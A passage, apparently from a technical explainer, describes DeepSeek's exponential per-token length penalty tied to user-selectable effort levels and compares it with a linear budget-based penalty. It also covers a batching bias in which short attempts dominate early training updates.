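Here $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length, $C_{\max}$ caps the penalty, and $k_0$ sets the penalty per token at the lowest effort level, $b_{\min}$. Raising the effort level $b$ by $\tau$ divides the penalty per token by about 2.7. Training compares attempts only with others at the same task and effort level. DeepSeek uses the penalty for single answers and for agents, and offers users three effort settings, at levels 50, 75 and 100.

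DeepSeek justifies the exponential by the marginal benefit of more reasoning. If the benefit of each extra token falls exponentially with length, training lengthens the reasoning until that benefit equals the penalty per token, so equal increases in $b$ add equal numbers of tokens.

An effort level sets only the penalty per token, so a user can't use it to demand an answer within 5,000 tokens. The linear penalty that came third in the comparison adapts this approach by using the stated budget to set the penalty per token. Neither company's choice is evidence that its reward trains better under a hard budget, since the two models differ in much more than their rewards.

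*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also describes a bias that could affect training under any budget. DeepSeek's system starts an update as soon as enough attempts have finished, so short attempts, which finish first, dominate the earliest batches. DeepSeek partly counters this by discarding some of the short attempts that return early. Without such a correction, an agent with a token budget would seem to comply with it more often at the start of training than it really does.
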